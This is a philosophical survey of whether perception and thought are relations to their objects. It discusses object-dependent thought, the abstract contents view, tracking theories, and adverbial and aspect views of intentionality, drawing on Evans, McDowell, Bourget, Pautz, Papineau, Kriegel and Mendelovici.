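Suppose Ann looks at the table and thinks "That earbud is mine". Gareth Evans held that a thought of this type "could not exist in the absence of the object or objects" it is about. Philosophers call such thoughts *object-dependent*. If Ann is hallucinating, she may still think there is an earbud on the table, since that thought does not depend on any particular earbud. But according to Evans and McDowell, she only seems to herself to be having a thought of the type "That earbud is mine". McDowell adds that if she says those words aloud, she says nothing true or false.

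Evans allowed that words, images and other thoughts may still pass through Ann's mind. These can explain why she reaches for the table just as she would if the earbud were real, since she believes that there is an earbud within reach. She is wrong about whether she is having a thought of a certain type, and McDowell accepts that people can make such mistakes about their own minds. Evans also held that if several things replace one another without a person noticing, the person does not have such a thought about any of them. So if someone keeps swapping the earbuds while Ann goes on thinking "that earbud", her thought may fail even though there is always an earbud in front of her.

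The theory does not cover all thoughts. Evans allowed that a name can get its meaning from a description, and that we can understand the name even if nothing fits the description. Le Verrier's "Vulcan" looks like a name of this sort. The theory therefore avoids much of the inventory problem.

Martin finds Evans more convincing about some thoughts than about others. Someone who recognises the politician Ken Livingstone and follows the news about him has a lasting ability to think of that one man, and uses it each time they think of him. A thought about Livingstone's double would not use that ability. But when Martin looks at the production line and thinks "Now that's yellow!", he uses an ability to think about whichever duck happens to be in front of him. If Dewey had come along instead of Huey, he would have used the same ability. So it seems reasonable to count the two thoughts as the same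 kind, although a different duck has to be yellow for each to be true. If we do, a hallucination could produce another thought of that kind with no duck at all. Burge would call that thought false, while McDowell says there is nothing to be true or false.

McDowell objects that any such account leaves the duck outside the thinker's mind. He argues that if the thinker's part of the thought could be the same with no duck, then nothing in it is directed at a duck, and adding an outside cause does not change that. Martin answers, for the case of experience, that two claims have been confused. We may have to mention Huey to describe correctly what an experience presents, even if Huey is not a constituent of the experience.

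Part of this dispute is about how to classify thoughts. If Barry and Harry each think "I am hungry", both thoughts lead the thinker to the kitchen, but one is about Barry and the other is about Harry. Evans treats this difference as fundamental to psychological explanation, while John Perry, who holds that a thought's role in a person's mind explains behaviour, treats the similarity as fundamental. Each can accept the facts the other appeals to.

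### Thinking "Pegasus" and thinking about Pegasus

*Radical relationism* is Marchesi's name for the view that every thought is a relation to what it is about, whether or not that thing exists. Like Evans and McDowell, Marchesi holds that someone who thinks about Angela Merkel is related to Merkel herself. Disjunctivists say that thoughts whose objects exist differ in kind from thoughts whose objects don't, but Marchesi gives the same account of both.

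The view depends on separating thinking "X" from thinking about X. When we ask "What is your thought?", we want to know which thought someone is having. When we ask "What is your thought about?", we want to know what it is directed at. Marchesi's treatment of "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" as two relations to one planet rests on this distinction. If E is Eva, who thinks both, and V is Venus, Marchesi writes:

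R(E, V) ∧ R\*(E, V)

Both relations can hold between Eva and Venus, just as a star can be both brighter and smaller than the sun.

Marchesi also applies the distinction to parts. He concludes that anyone who thinks about a horse thinks about its front left hoof, although they may think "horse" without thinking "front left hoof". A relationist need not accept this, because a relation to a whole is not always a relation to each of its parts. For example, we can pat a horse without patting its hoof.

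An anonymous reviewer suggested to Marchesi that the same distinction could serve a philosopher who thinks that relations do require existing things. That philosopher could say that a child can think "Pegasus" but cannot think *about* Pegasus, because Pegasus does not exist. This comes close to the view of Evans and McDowell, except that they would say the child only seems to have a thought. Marchesi regards the suggestion as coherent but rejects it because it denies that we can think about what does not exist.

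The reviewer's proposal has a further difficulty. For Marchesi, thinking "Pegasus" *is* standing in a certain relation to Pegasus. Anyone who denies that there can be such a relation must say what else thinking "Pegasus" is. It might be a relation to something abstract, or a way of thinking that involves no relation. Either way, thinking "Hesperus" might be the same sort of state. Venus would then be related to that thought as the cup is to Ann's experience in the argument from hallucination, and we would again have to ask what the real object is needed to explain.

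## Properties and propositions as the things experience relates us to

Suppose Ann sees a red ball on Monday and has an exactly similar hallucination on Tuesday. If the argument from hallucination succeeds, the two experiences are of the same kind, and what they share cannot be a ball. But on both days it seemed to her that something red and round was there. Being red and being round are properties, and they still exist when the ball is gone. According to the abstract contents view, each experience is a relation to such properties, or to a proposition that combines them.

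Bourget holds this view, and so does Chalmers in *Perception and the Fall from Eden*. Pautz, in *An Argument Against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience*, illustrates it with the experience of an orange moving slowly to the right. On the version he sets out, this experience is a relation between a person and the abstract entity <being round, being orange, moving to the right>. The orange has these properties, while the person *experientially represents* them, which she can do even if nothing near her has them.

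The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* points out that "abstract" has no standard definition. Philosophers agree that numbers are abstract, if they exist, and that rocks and people are not. For this debate, it is enough that abstract things have no position in space or time.

Byrne (2023), in *Papineau on Sensory Experience*, imagines attending to the colour of a yellow ball while God destroys the ball but keeps the observer's visual system in the same state. The observer notices no change and reports that he is still attending to the colour of the ball. On the abstract contents view he is partly right, because he is still aware of yellowness, though nothing yellow is there. The view therefore explains what he is aware of without a private yellow object, and it allows seeing and hallucinating to be the same kind of event. Byrne calls the idea that we can be aware of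 a colour in this way "Moorean", after Moore's 1903 paper, though Moore later insisted that nobody can see blue without seeing something blue.

### Weighing two kilograms

Bourget's comparison with mass makes it seem less strange that a brain could produce a relation to something outside space and time. A two-kilogram bag of sugar is related to the number 2 just by its own nature, without anything passing between them, and Ann's brain might relate her to redness in the same way.

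But the number we relate the bag to depends on the unit we choose. The same mass is 2,000 grams or about 4.4 pounds. Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, follows Hartry Field's argument that we should always be able to replace explanations that mention numbers with explanations that mention only the masses and lengths themselves. If experience is like mass in this respect too, Ann's experience is really a state of Ann, and "red" is a convenient label for it.

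Bourget therefore has to show that redness belongs to the experience in a way that the number 2 does not belong to the bag. We don't choose a unit before deciding whether an experience is of red or of green, which helps his case. He also argues from introspection.

### The argument from introspection

1. When Ann attends to her experience, she finds a state that she can describe only as an experience of a red ball, or in words that mean the same.
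2. "Red" and "ball" stand for properties that we expect external things to have, not for features of minds.
3. In using these words, she is describing what the experience is like in itself. She is not saying, for example, that red balls sometimes cause experiences of this type.
4. Words for non-mental properties could describe the experience in itself only if those properties, or a thing that has them, helped to make it up.
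5. The experience could have been just as it is without any red ball.
6. So the properties themselves help to make up the experience, and the best way to understand this is that the experience is a relation to them.

We have seen that "stabbing" can describe a pain without standing for a part of it. Words for shapes are harder to explain this way. Pautz points out that nobody could say what it is to be a Japanese flag without mentioning something round. He thinks it is equally obvious that nobody could say what it is to experience the moving orange without using "round" and "moving to the right". He rejects the suggestion that we mention shapes only because round things usually cause such experiences. If objects of various shapes regularly caused headaches, he argues, we would not be tempted to think that those shapes were part of what it is to have the headaches.

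The fourth step is the weak one, because we may need a word to say what a state is even though the state does not relate us to what the word stands for. On D'Ambrosio's account, for example, we describe Mary's experience of a red square by saying what would make it succeed. We use the word "red" in that description, but on this account the experience does not relate her to redness.

Pautz doesn't claim that his point about shapes shows that experience relates us to properties. He observes that naive realists and believers in sense-data can accept the point too. He is even open to a *nominalist* version of his own theory, on which there are no properties and representing that something is round can't be analysed any further. Papineau replies that he can't see what representing would be if it didn't involve a proposition, a property or something similar. That may be a good reason to prefer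 the version with properties, but it comes from the theory of representation, not from introspection. Pautz also rejects a related and more famous argument, which starts from Moore's remark that awareness seems transparent.

Another objection is that introspection is unreliable. It seems to suggest to Ann that an actual ball is part of her experience, and it would seem to suggest the same on Tuesday, when there is no ball. Bourget denies that introspection suggests this, for reasons connected with his reading of "I am experiencing a red ball". He adds that even if it did, it could be wrong about the ball and still right that something from outside the mind helps to make up the experience. But we distrust introspection about the ball because it would suggest a ball whether or not one was there. Those who think that content is a feature of the mind say that introspection would also suggest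 something from outside the mind whether or not there was anything of the sort.

### The argument from truth

When a man hallucinates a red ball in an empty room, his experience is wrong about the room. A printed sentence can be wrong only because people have given it a meaning, but an experience seems able to be wrong without anyone interpreting it. Bourget argues that the best explanation is that experience relates us to something abstract.

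One explanation would be that the experience is a relation to a set of possible worlds, meaning all the complete ways things could be in which a red ball is bouncing there. The experience would then be true if the actual world belonged to the set. Bourget rejects this because we do not seem to find sets of worlds when we attend to our experiences, and because he does not want an experience to depend on the existence of worlds that are merely possible. He prefers to say that it is a relation to a *possible state of affairs*. In this case, if we leave out the location, the state of affairs is that there is something red that is a ball and is bouncing:

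∃x(Red(x) ∧ Ball(x) ∧ Bouncing(x))

It consists of three properties joined by "there is something that has". The explanation is then short:

1. The man's experience relates him to this state of affairs.
2. The state of affairs obtains if and only if something has all three properties.
3. The experience is true if and only if the state of affairs obtains.
4. So the experience is true if and only if a red ball is bouncing.

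The properties in the experience are the ones that real balls have, so we don't need an account of how something in the mind could match something outside it. Mendelovici thinks that contents are features of the mind, so she does need such an account, and she has proposed one.

She objects to the second step. A state of affairs that obtains is a fact, a concrete part of the world, while one that does not obtain is at best an abstract object. It is hard to see how the same thing could be either. Bourget answers that zebras do not eat aluminium, but it could have been a fact that they did. So failing to obtain is not part of the nature of this state of affairs, and the same one could have obtained. If we still want to treat facts as a different kind of thing, we can say that a state of affairs obtains when it corresponds to a fact. The state of affairs about the ball obtains when something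 has the three properties, and we can give similar rules for more complicated cases.

The third step is more doubtful. In Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue, one character grants that experiences relate us to propositions and that some propositions obtain, but insists that saying this makes the experiences true is a further claim. Bourget replies in a footnote that part of the meaning of "true" is that what you believe is true if it is a fact.

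He seems right about belief. But people can relate to the same state of affairs in other ways. A girl may imagine that a red ball is bouncing in the next room, and she has made no mistake if there is no ball there. So the state of affairs explains *which* condition the man's experience concerns, but not why his experience is wrong when the condition fails and her imagining is not. Bourget partly accepts this. He thinks that experiencing is in itself neither like believing nor like desiring, and that when we speak of an experience's truth conditions, we mean those it would have if we added an attitude such as belief. He still gives a good explanation of which condition the experience concerns. Someone who denies the relation has to say what makes the man's experience concern a red ball rather than a green one, without appealing to redness as part of the experience.

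### Wanting a beer and thinking of Bigfoot

If the abstract contents view also applies to desires, a thirsty man's desire for a beer is a relation to a proposition. One character in the dialogue objects that he wants beer, which is concrete. The defender of the view replies that he wants to *have* a beer. His desire relates him to the proposition that he has one, but it is not a desire for a proposition, just as weighing two kilograms is not weighing a number.

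The thirsty character still objects that even a proposition about a concrete beer is abstract, whereas what he wants is concrete. The defender answers that if the character gets his beer, the proposition will be a fact, and a fact is as concrete as anything could be. Until then, no theory can give his desire a concrete content of this sort, because there are no concrete facts that do not obtain. This reply seems sufficient. The objection would be good if the view implied that a proposition could quench his thirst, but the view implies only that his wanting something consists in a relation to a proposition.

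Kriegel raises a similar objection about thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that the view implies that when we seem to be thinking of a flesh-and-blood Bigfoot, we are really thinking of something abstract. We can answer this by distinguishing what a thought is about from what it relates us to. The thought is about Bigfoot, and our relation to certain properties is supposed to explain why. These properties may include being made of flesh and being in a forest now. Nothing abstract has them, so a thought that involves them represents a concrete creature.

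A deeper worry is that if what an experience is like comes from the things it relates us to, and these are abstract, we might expect to notice their abstractness. Bourget thinks that in a way we do. When he attends to his visual experience, he finds a way the world could be, but no trace of a particular object, place or time that could not figure in another experience. This is not quite the same as finding something abstract. The red of a ball seems to be on a surface across the room, whereas redness itself, if it is abstract, is not anywhere. Bourget can say that the red seems to be across the room because the experience also relates him to the property of being across the room, which need not itself be located there.

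Kriegel also thinks the view makes it too hard to know about particular things. When Ann sees the ball, she can apparently come to believe that *this* ball is red simply by accepting what her experience presents. If the experience presents only properties, she must infer that some particular ball has them. Bourget accepts this consequence and thinks it is no worse than Russell's view that we know external things by description. He adds that Kriegel's adverbialism does not help, since sensing in a certain way does not present a particular ball either.

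### A red that nothing has

The properties in Ann's hallucination do have instances elsewhere, because other things are round. It is less clear whether colours have instances. The red we experience seems to be a warm, vivid quality spread evenly over the surface of a tomato. Physicists find no such quality there, but they do find that the surface reflects light with a wavelength of about 650 nanometres, which does not seem to be the same thing. Bourget writes "red\*" for the quality as we experience it, to leave open whether it is what "red" ordinarily means.

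Chalmers describes a Garden of Eden where everything was just as it appeared. An apple that looked red there was "gloriously, perfectly, and primitively red". He thinks apples in our world are not red in that way. If he is right, someone who sees a real apple in good light and someone who hallucinates a red apple are both aware of a colour that nothing has.

Whether we can be aware of such a colour depends on whether properties exist only in the things that have them (the *Aristotelian* view) or independently of those things (the *Platonic* view).

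| | Aristotelian view | Platonic view |
|---|---|---|
| When red\* exists | Only if something is red\* | Whether or not anything is red\* |
| If no surface or other thing is red\* | There is no red\* for experience to relate us to | Experience can still relate us to red\* |
| Main cost | Red\* must be a physical property after all, although it does not seem to be one | There are properties outside space and time, some of which nothing has |

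An Aristotelian can explain experiences of many things that do not exist. Being a unicorn involves being a horse and having a horn. Since there are horses and horns, the experience of a unicorn can be a relation to these simpler properties together. Bourget thinks the impossible figures in Escher's pictures will also turn out to combine simpler properties. But red\* does not seem to consist of simpler properties, so this strategy does not help if nothing is red\*.

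Aristotelians therefore have to say that red\* *is* a physical property, such as the tendency to reflect certain light. They can appeal to the *phenomenal concept strategy*. Ann has one concept of the colour from seeing it and another from physics, and she can't tell just by thinking that they pick out the same property, just as nobody could work out by thought alone that Hesperus was Phosphorus. Many physicalists use this strategy to explain why conscious states do not seem to be brain states. Bourget thinks the Aristotelian position is consistent but doubts that it is right, because he thinks the mismatch between red\* and any reflectance is real.

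The strategy also fits awkwardly with the argument from introspection, which relies on introspection to show that a property of external things is part of our experience. The strategy requires us not to rely on introspection to identify that property. The two positions are consistent, since one can know that there is a stranger in the house without knowing who he is. But the less we can learn about red\* through introspection, the harder it is to be sure that red\* is not a feature of the mind.

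Aristotelians must also deal with false states of affairs. In 1912 Russell avoided these by treating what looks like a relation to a proposition as a relation to several universals at once. Bourget sketches a modern version in which experience has a fixed set of dimensions, including place, time and colour. An experience of a patch of red relates us to a region in this space of possibilities, and an experience of a whole scene is many such experiences unified. The idea works only if we never experience anything much more complicated, such as that something is red *or* green. Seeing one ball push another poses some difficulty, but Bourget suggests we might analyse it as seeing a mover next to something moved. Alternatively, Aristotelians can accept that any combination of existing properties also exists, in the undemanding sense in which the combination of the Moon and Ann's left shoe exists.

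Platonists can accept that red\* exists without any of this, but many philosophers find it extravagant to posit a second realm, outside space and time, just so that experience can have the structure it seems to have. Bourget answers that the realm could be small, since people and animals experience only a limited range of colours, shapes and other simple properties. Nor does the theory need a property for every experience that anyone could have. Similarly, the theory that a high five is a relation between two people applies to merely possible high fives without implying that everyone we could high-five exists. But if only some colours exist, we may wonder how brains produce experiences of just those. Bourget suggests that laws of nature might connect brain states only with the properties that exist. This would work, but it makes the laws look conveniently designed.

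In the dialogue, the view's defender says we are entitled to believe in whatever best explains what we know. His opponent accepts this principle but denies that Platonic properties explain how we represent anything.

Others object to the idea of experiencing a quality that has no instance. *Hallucination Without Sensible Qualities* defends a qualified form of the principle that experience puts a quality before the mind only by presenting an instance of it, and calls the alternative "seemingly bizarre". According to Pautz (2024), in *Perception and illusion*, Umrao Sethi has argued that an experience can teach us what a colour is like only if the colour is actually present in it. These objections closely resemble the phenomenal principle, on which the case for sense-data rested, so anyone who rejected that principle is unlikely to accept them without further argument. Still, a hallucination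 of a new shade could apparently teach Ann what the shade is like, and the view does not explain how she learns this from a property that neither she nor anything around her has.

Combining Chalmers's claim about colours with the argument from truth raises a further problem. If Ann's experience of a tomato is true only if something is red\*, and nothing is, then her experience is false, and so is every other experience of colour. Chalmers can soften this by allowing that a tomato is red in a less demanding sense, because it has whatever property normally causes such experiences. But then whether an experience is true in the ordinary sense depends on its usual causes as well as on the state of affairs it relates us to, so the short four-step explanation is no longer enough.

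### How a relation could bring something before the mind

Thinking that grass is green is different for the thinker from thinking that 2 + 2 = 4, and it leads to different further thoughts and actions. It is hard to see how any relation to an independent thing could have these effects. Ann, for example, lives on the same planet as a famous singer and is shorter than he is, but neither relation makes her aware of him. Bourget and Mendelovici call this difficulty the *metaphysical problem*, and their dialogue raises it first against the naive view.

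Defenders of abstract contents hope to avoid the problem by pointing out that a singer is somewhere else, whereas a proposition has no location. Their opponents reply that something without a location is not where Ann is either. If anything, abstract contents make the problem worse, because Ann's thinking happens at a certain time and has effects, and abstract things do not seem able to affect anything.

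Papineau has turned this last point into an argument. In *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2023), he says that conscious states are "here-and-now, concrete facts with causes and effects".

 A relation to an abstract property that nothing nearby has cannot be such a fact, he argues, so experience cannot be such a relation.

Pautz agrees that the property of being round causes nothing, but denies that Ann's *standing in a relation* to it must therefore cause nothing. On his theory, she stands in that relation because of the state of her brain. Philosophers often count something as a cause when it depends on physical causes in this way and the effect would not have happened without it. If Ann had not experienced a ball on her right, she would not have reached to the right, so her experience can count as a cause of her reaching.

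Byrne adds that three explosions can explain why there were three bangs, although the number 3 is abstract. Papineau replies that we can state the cause without the number: there was an explosion, and another, and another, and no more. He also says that science has found no other causes that consist in relations of this kind to abstract things.

Papineau's reply works for the explosions because we have another description of the same fact. To treat Ann's reaching in the same way, we would describe the state of her brain and leave out redness and roundness. It may then seem that her brain state alone causes her to reach, just as a bag tips the scales because of its mass, not the number 2. Pautz can reply that this worry arises for any cause that depends on smaller ones, yet few people conclude that bricks do not break windows. But a brick consists of its particles, whereas redness is not part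 of Ann's brain. So Pautz has shown that the relation could pass an accepted test for being a cause, but it remains unclear what redness contributes.

Bourget, writing for those who take Platonic properties seriously, suggests that experience is not physical and that laws of nature connect it with the brain. If these laws involve relations to abstract properties, those relations make a difference to what happens. He admits that nobody has found plausible laws of this kind.

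Even if the relation can have effects, we have not yet explained how it makes Ann aware of anything. The dialogue offers an analogy with the Platonic view that a ball is red because it *instantiates* redness, which is a relation to an abstract property. On this view, relations to abstract things already make concrete things the way they are. If there can be one such relation, there could be a second, representing, which makes minds the way they are.

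The opponent has two doubts about this. First, instantiation may not be a relation. If the ball is red only because a relation holds between it and redness, it seems that the ball, redness and this relation must stand in some further relation, and so on without end. One way to stop this regress, known as *Bradley's regress*, is to deny that instantiation is a relation. Second, instantiation may be the only relation through which abstract things can affect concrete ones, in which case another such relation would be just as mysterious as before. The defender answers that metaphysicians have plausible solutions to the regress and that he does not mind having two special relations.

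The analogy also doesn't explain how a relation to a property could make anyone aware of that property, which was the original question. Instantiation may show that such a relation can make a thing be a certain way, as a ball is red because it instantiates redness. But the ball is not aware of red. Ann is aware of red when she hallucinates a red ball, and she does not have to be red herself.

Bourget replies, "of course it is mysterious!" He says that the relation view describes the structure of consciousness and was never meant to explain how consciousness arises, which nobody can explain. This is fair up to a point, and describing a structure may be a useful first step. Papineau calls Pautz's relation "a kind of magic". He grants that the position is coherent but thinks it explains nothing. Ducasse made much the same complaint about Moore's indefinable relation. If the mystery is equally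 great on every theory, it gives us no reason to reject the relation view. But someone who thinks contents are features of the mind only has to explain how Ann comes to be in a conscious state, not also how that state comes to be related to a property outside it.

### Explaining the relation by tracking

Some philosophers think the relation need not be mysterious, because we can explain it in ordinary scientific terms. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel describes this as the main approach to intentionality since the late 1970s. Its central idea is that a brain state represents a condition by *tracking* it, which means roughly that the state occurs in response to that condition. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, who was once an adverbialist, have applied the idea to conscious experience.

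Theories of this sort differ in whether they rely on causes, information or function. Function helps explain mistakes. A petrol gauge stuck at "full" misrepresents an empty tank because its function is to indicate how much petrol there is. Natural selection could have given a state of the visual system the function of indicating red things. When the same state occurs in a hallucination, it still represents red, although nothing red caused it.

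If the theory is right, the relation between Ann and redness is no more magical than the relation between the gauge and the petrol. The theory also makes Platonic properties unnecessary for colour, because the visual system tracks a property that surfaces really have. But this property is presumably a reflectance, so the difference between reflectances and red\* becomes a problem for the theory. Papineau points out that blue surfaces reflect light much as green ones do and quite differently from purple ones, although blue looks more like purple than like green. Byrne answers that things are similar only in particular respects, so colours may be alike in one respect while their reflectances differ in another. A tracking theorist would still need to say which feature of the reflectances corresponds to the likeness we see.

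Tracking theories also face the metaphysical problem again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that merely tracking something does not seem to make it available to introspection or reasoning. The gauge tracks the petrol but is not aware of it. Tracking theorists usually add that the state must have a suitable role in guiding belief and action. This explains how Ann can use what she represents. People disagree about whether it also explains what her experience is like, as they do about physical explanations of consciousness in general.

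Pautz argues that no physical relation could be the one that experience requires. He imagines an exact duplicate of Ann's brain that forms by chance in an otherwise empty universe.

1. What a person experiences depends only on the state of the brain.
2. So the duplicate could have the experience of a round orange moving to the right.
3. This experience relates the duplicate to being round and moving to the right.
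4. The duplicate has never interacted with anything round or moving, and none of its states has the function of indicating such things.
5. So the relation is not tracking or any other physical relation.

Pautz concludes that the relation is basic, though he allows that a brain state might guarantee it holds. A tracking theorist will reject the first step and say that the duplicate has no visual experience, since its states track nothing. This reply is consistent, and our judgements about such a remote case may not be very reliable.

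But the first step also matters for ordinary brains. Papineau observes that on a tracking theory, the same inner state would feel different if it had a different cause in the environment, and different inner states could feel the same if they had the same cause. Bourget's comparison with mass was meant to preserve the idea that Ann stands in the relation to redness simply through her own nature. A tracking theory gives this up, because the relation would depend partly on what had caused such states in her or her ancestors.

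## Content as a feature of the state itself

Unlike tracking theorists, defenders of the aspect view hold that Ann's experience depends only on how she is in herself, and they deny that it relates her to redness. They think the content of an experience is a feature of the experience, much as slowness is a feature of a slow walk. Ann's walk can be slow without having slowness as its object.

### Thinking Bigfoot-wise

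Kriegel (2007), in *Intentional Inexistence and Phenomenal Intentionality*, applies this idea to thoughts of what does not exist, such as Bigfoot. He rejects one of the three claims in the puzzle about Vulcan, that thinking of something is a relation to it. He proposes instead that someone who thinks of Bigfoot thinks *Bigfoot-wise*. Representing Bigfoot-wise is a monadic property that belongs primarily to the thought, and the thinker represents Bigfoot by having such a thought.

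Kriegel claims only that the new wording makes the idea intelligible, by showing that we can describe thinking without mentioning a relation. He also allows that thoughts are often related to what they are about. When Ann thinks of her mother, her thought may well be related to her mother, but that relation results from the thought's representing mother-wise and does not explain why the thought is about her.

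The obvious difficulty is saying what property representing Bigfoot-wise is. Kriegel considers the printed word "Bigfoot". Apart from its relations to other things, the word has little except a shape, and the same shape could mean New York City in another language. So nothing in the word itself makes it represent Bigfoot. If thoughts were like words in this respect, there would be no property of representing Bigfoot-wise.

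Kriegel answers that conscious states have something that words lack, their *phenomenal character*, or what it is like to be in them. He argues as follows:

1. Some conscious states are about something purely because of what they are like.
2. What a conscious state is like is a non-relational property of it.
3. So some conscious states are about something purely because of a non-relational property.

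To support the first premise, Kriegel asks us to imagine Ann watching pictures of red apples on a screen. Sometimes an operator replaces the picture with one of a green apple. At other times the operator presses a button that rewires Ann's brain, so that what looked red now looks green. Ann cannot tell which has happened, because either way it seems to her that something on the screen has changed. Kriegel concludes that her experience is directed at the world by its nature.

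To support the second premise, Kriegel imagines a soul floating in empty space that happens to have experiences just like Ann's. The soul has nothing around it to be related to, so he infers that what its experiences are like cannot be a matter of relations. But this shows only that the experiences do not depend on relations to *surrounding* things. Abstract properties would be as available there as anywhere else, and Pautz used a similar example to argue that experience is a relation to them. Kriegel has other objections to abstract contents, but the floating soul does not strengthen them.

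Philosophers such as Dretske reason in the opposite direction. They agree that what an experience is like makes it about something, but they think being about something is always a relation, so they conclude that what an experience is like is relational too. Kriegel concedes there may be no way to choose between the two arguments without assuming what is in dispute.

His account also requires conscious *thoughts* to have a phenomenal character that fits their content. This is easier to accept for someone who pictures Bigfoot than for someone who merely thinks that Bigfoot is a hoax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example Kriegel gave later, in which the same sounds form a report of a distant war in one language and a bedtime story in another. Speakers of the two languages would surely have different experiences when they heard those sounds. Robert Wilson experimented on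 himself. He thought that George Bush was president, and the thought came with images from television. After a short walk round the room, he had the same thought again and noticed nothing distinctive.

Wilson's first thought is not much of a problem, since two experiences could differ in character and still have the same content. The second is more troubling, because if a conscious thought about Bush can occur with no character that marks it as about him, then its character cannot be what makes it about him. Kriegel would have to say that Wilson overlooked something, and it is hard to see how either of them could settle the matter by introspecting again.

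### Where words and unconscious states get their content

Even if conscious states represent without a relation, printed words and unconscious beliefs apparently do not. In his second step, Kriegel proposes that these represent Bigfoot through a relation to *conscious representations* of Bigfoot. Since those conscious representations exist, the relation can hold without Bigfoot existing.

One of Kriegel's arguments for this step is that a representation must be able to represent something *to* someone. If Ann consciously sees a rabbit, her experience represents the rabbit to her. If a rabbit flashes past too quickly for her to notice, her visual system may still represent it, but not to her. Kriegel concludes that only conscious states represent to someone in their own right, and that other representations depend on them. The argument depends heavily on what "to" means. An unnoticed rabbit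 might still make Ann step aside, and someone who thinks that representing consists in guiding behaviour will say that the rabbit was represented to her in the only sense that matters.

Kriegel's other argument starts from Dennett's view that a thing has content only if it is useful to interpret it as having content. An interpretation is itself a representation, so it would need a further interpretation to give it content, and so on without end. To stop the regress, some representations must have content that no interpretation gives them, and Kriegel thinks conscious states are the natural candidates. The regress is a real problem for Dennett's view as Kriegel describes it. But a tracking theorist can stop it another way, since on a tracking theory a petrol gauge represents the level of petrol whether or not anyone interprets it. The argument therefore favours conscious states only if the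 first step has already shown that they, and not tracking states, have content of their own.

Philosophers who accept that other states derive their content from consciousness disagree about how. Take Ann's belief that grass is green, which she still has while asleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle identifies such a belief with a disposition to have the corresponding conscious thought. Others say it gets its content from its place in a network of states that includes conscious ones. In later work, Kriegel says it has the content an ideal interpreter would give it. Mendelovici, Farkas and Pitt have defended the stronger view that phenomenal intentionality is the only kind there is. On that view, if Ann's belief involves no conscious state while she sleeps, it is, strictly speaking, not about grass.

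### Doing without merely intentional objects

In a second paper, Kriegel (2008), in *The dispensability of (merely) intentional objects*, asks whether we have to believe in objects that exist only because someone thinks of them. He calls these *merely intentional objects*. A tree that Jimmy sees is an intentional object, but not merely one, because it would exist if nobody looked at it. Johnny hallucinates a tree exactly like it. Kriegel thinks the natural thing to say is that Johnny's hallucination has no object, since there is no tree. Philosophers have resisted this because of an argument:

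1. Every seeing of a tree has an intentional object.
2. Seeing a tree and hallucinating one are intentional states of the same kind.
3. Intentional states of the same kind have the same kind of object.
4. So every hallucination of a tree has an intentional object.

Anyone who accepts the conclusion has to say whether the hallucinated tree is abstract, mental or non-existent. Disjunctivists avoid the conclusion by rejecting the second premise, and Kriegel avoids it by rejecting the third. If seeing a tree and hallucinating one are the same kind of state because both represent tree-wise, the seeing can have an object even though the hallucination has none.

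Sentences that seem to mention such objects can then be reworded. "The dragon I dreamt of last night was yellow" becomes "I dreamt of a yellow dragon last night", and then "I dreamt yellow-dragon-wise last night". Kriegel thinks this may even be closer to what we ordinarily mean than a relational reading is. Neither "Jimmy loves Shrek" nor "Jimmy loves Shrek-wise" implies that there is such an ogre, whereas "Jimmy stands in the relation of loving to Shrek" does. But the ordinary sentence does imply that Jimmy loves something. Kriegel replies that his version implies that Jimmy loves *somehow*, or "something-wise". This seems to rename the conclusion of the inference more than it explains the inference.

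Crane also denies that an intentional object has to be an entity, so one can do without merely intentional objects and still speak of what a thought is about. Doing without them does not require the aspect view either. One could hold that thinking of a dragon is a relation to a set of properties, but that the thought is about a dragon and not about the properties. Kriegel calls this "content adverbialism" and counts it as a version of *adverbialism* because it denies that thinking is a relation to what the thought is about, though it is very close to the view that Bourget defends as the *relation* view. Kriegel does not favour it, since he is suspicious of abstract things.

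The two philosophers use their labels to answer different questions. Kriegel asks whether a thought of Bigfoot is a relation to Bigfoot, and Bourget agrees with him that it is not. Bourget asks whether the thought is a relation to anything outside the mind. Bigfoot's nonexistence supports answering no to the first question but leaves the second open. To settle the second, Kriegel has to rely on his objections to abstract contents, or show that contents can explain what they are meant to explain if they are features of the mind.

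### Contents as aspects of experience

Mendelovici has developed the aspect view in the most detail. For Bourget and Mendelovici, an *aspect* of a state can be the state itself, a part that depends on it, one of its properties, or a property of one of those properties. In the version their dialogue discusses most, the content of an experience of redness is the experience's own "reddish" phenomenal character. Representing a red triangle is having an experience with a "reddish-trianglish" character, and this character is what the person represents.

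The view's main attraction is that it avoids two problems for relational theories. It has no inventory problem, because a mind that supplies its own contents does not need to draw them from a stock of ordinary things or uninstantiated properties. It also seems to avoid the metaphysical problem, because the content is already part of Ann's state and no relation has to bring it before her mind.

An opponent in the dialogue complains that he can find no "bluish-trianglish" feature in his experience, only a blue triangle that seems to be out in the world. The view's defender replies that the opponent has found the feature but failed to recognise it. According to the defender, the triangle seems to be in a certain place because the experience has a further feature that amounts to representing that place. The opponent thinks this merely relabels everything he is aware of as part of his mind.

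The reply depends on a distinction that Bourget takes from Mendelovici. The *deep nature* of a content is what it really is, which on her view is something mental. Its *superficial character* is the set of features by which we identify it, and which we can notice without any theory. A thirsty man's desire can seem to have something concrete as its content, a beer on the table, even though the deep nature of that content is mental. He still doesn't want a mental beer, because only a real one would satisfy his desire.

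Bourget rejects the distinction in a footnote to the dialogue. He argues that one cannot "shave off" what a content tells us from what it is, since a content just *is* what a mental state represents. Mendelovici answers that defenders of abstract contents need the distinction too, because they say the content of the man's desire is abstract even though it seems concrete. Bourget denies this because he thinks the content, on reflection, seems to be just what he says it is, the proposition that the man has a beer.

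We draw a similar distinction between water's nature, which nobody can discover by drinking it, and the features by which we recognise it, such as its taste and transparency. But those features are effects of water's nature on us. A content does not appear to us by acting on our senses, so Mendelovici needs to explain how it can have features that make it seem unlike what it is. She especially needs to explain this because she uses those features to explain truth.

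### How a feature of a mind could be true

Walter Ott argued in 2016 that intentionality necessarily involves a relation to the world outside the mind, and that most theories of phenomenal intentionality do not explain how consciousness could provide one. The May 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on phenomenal intentionality distinguishes three replies. The first, given by Pautz, Speaks and Bourget, is that consciousness is itself a relation to something outside the mind, but this gives up the advantages that Kriegel claims for a non-relational theory. The second is to deny that aboutness by itself connects us to the world. The third is to hold that a non-relational state can connect us to the world in some further way. Ott ends by suggesting that resemblance could provide this connection.

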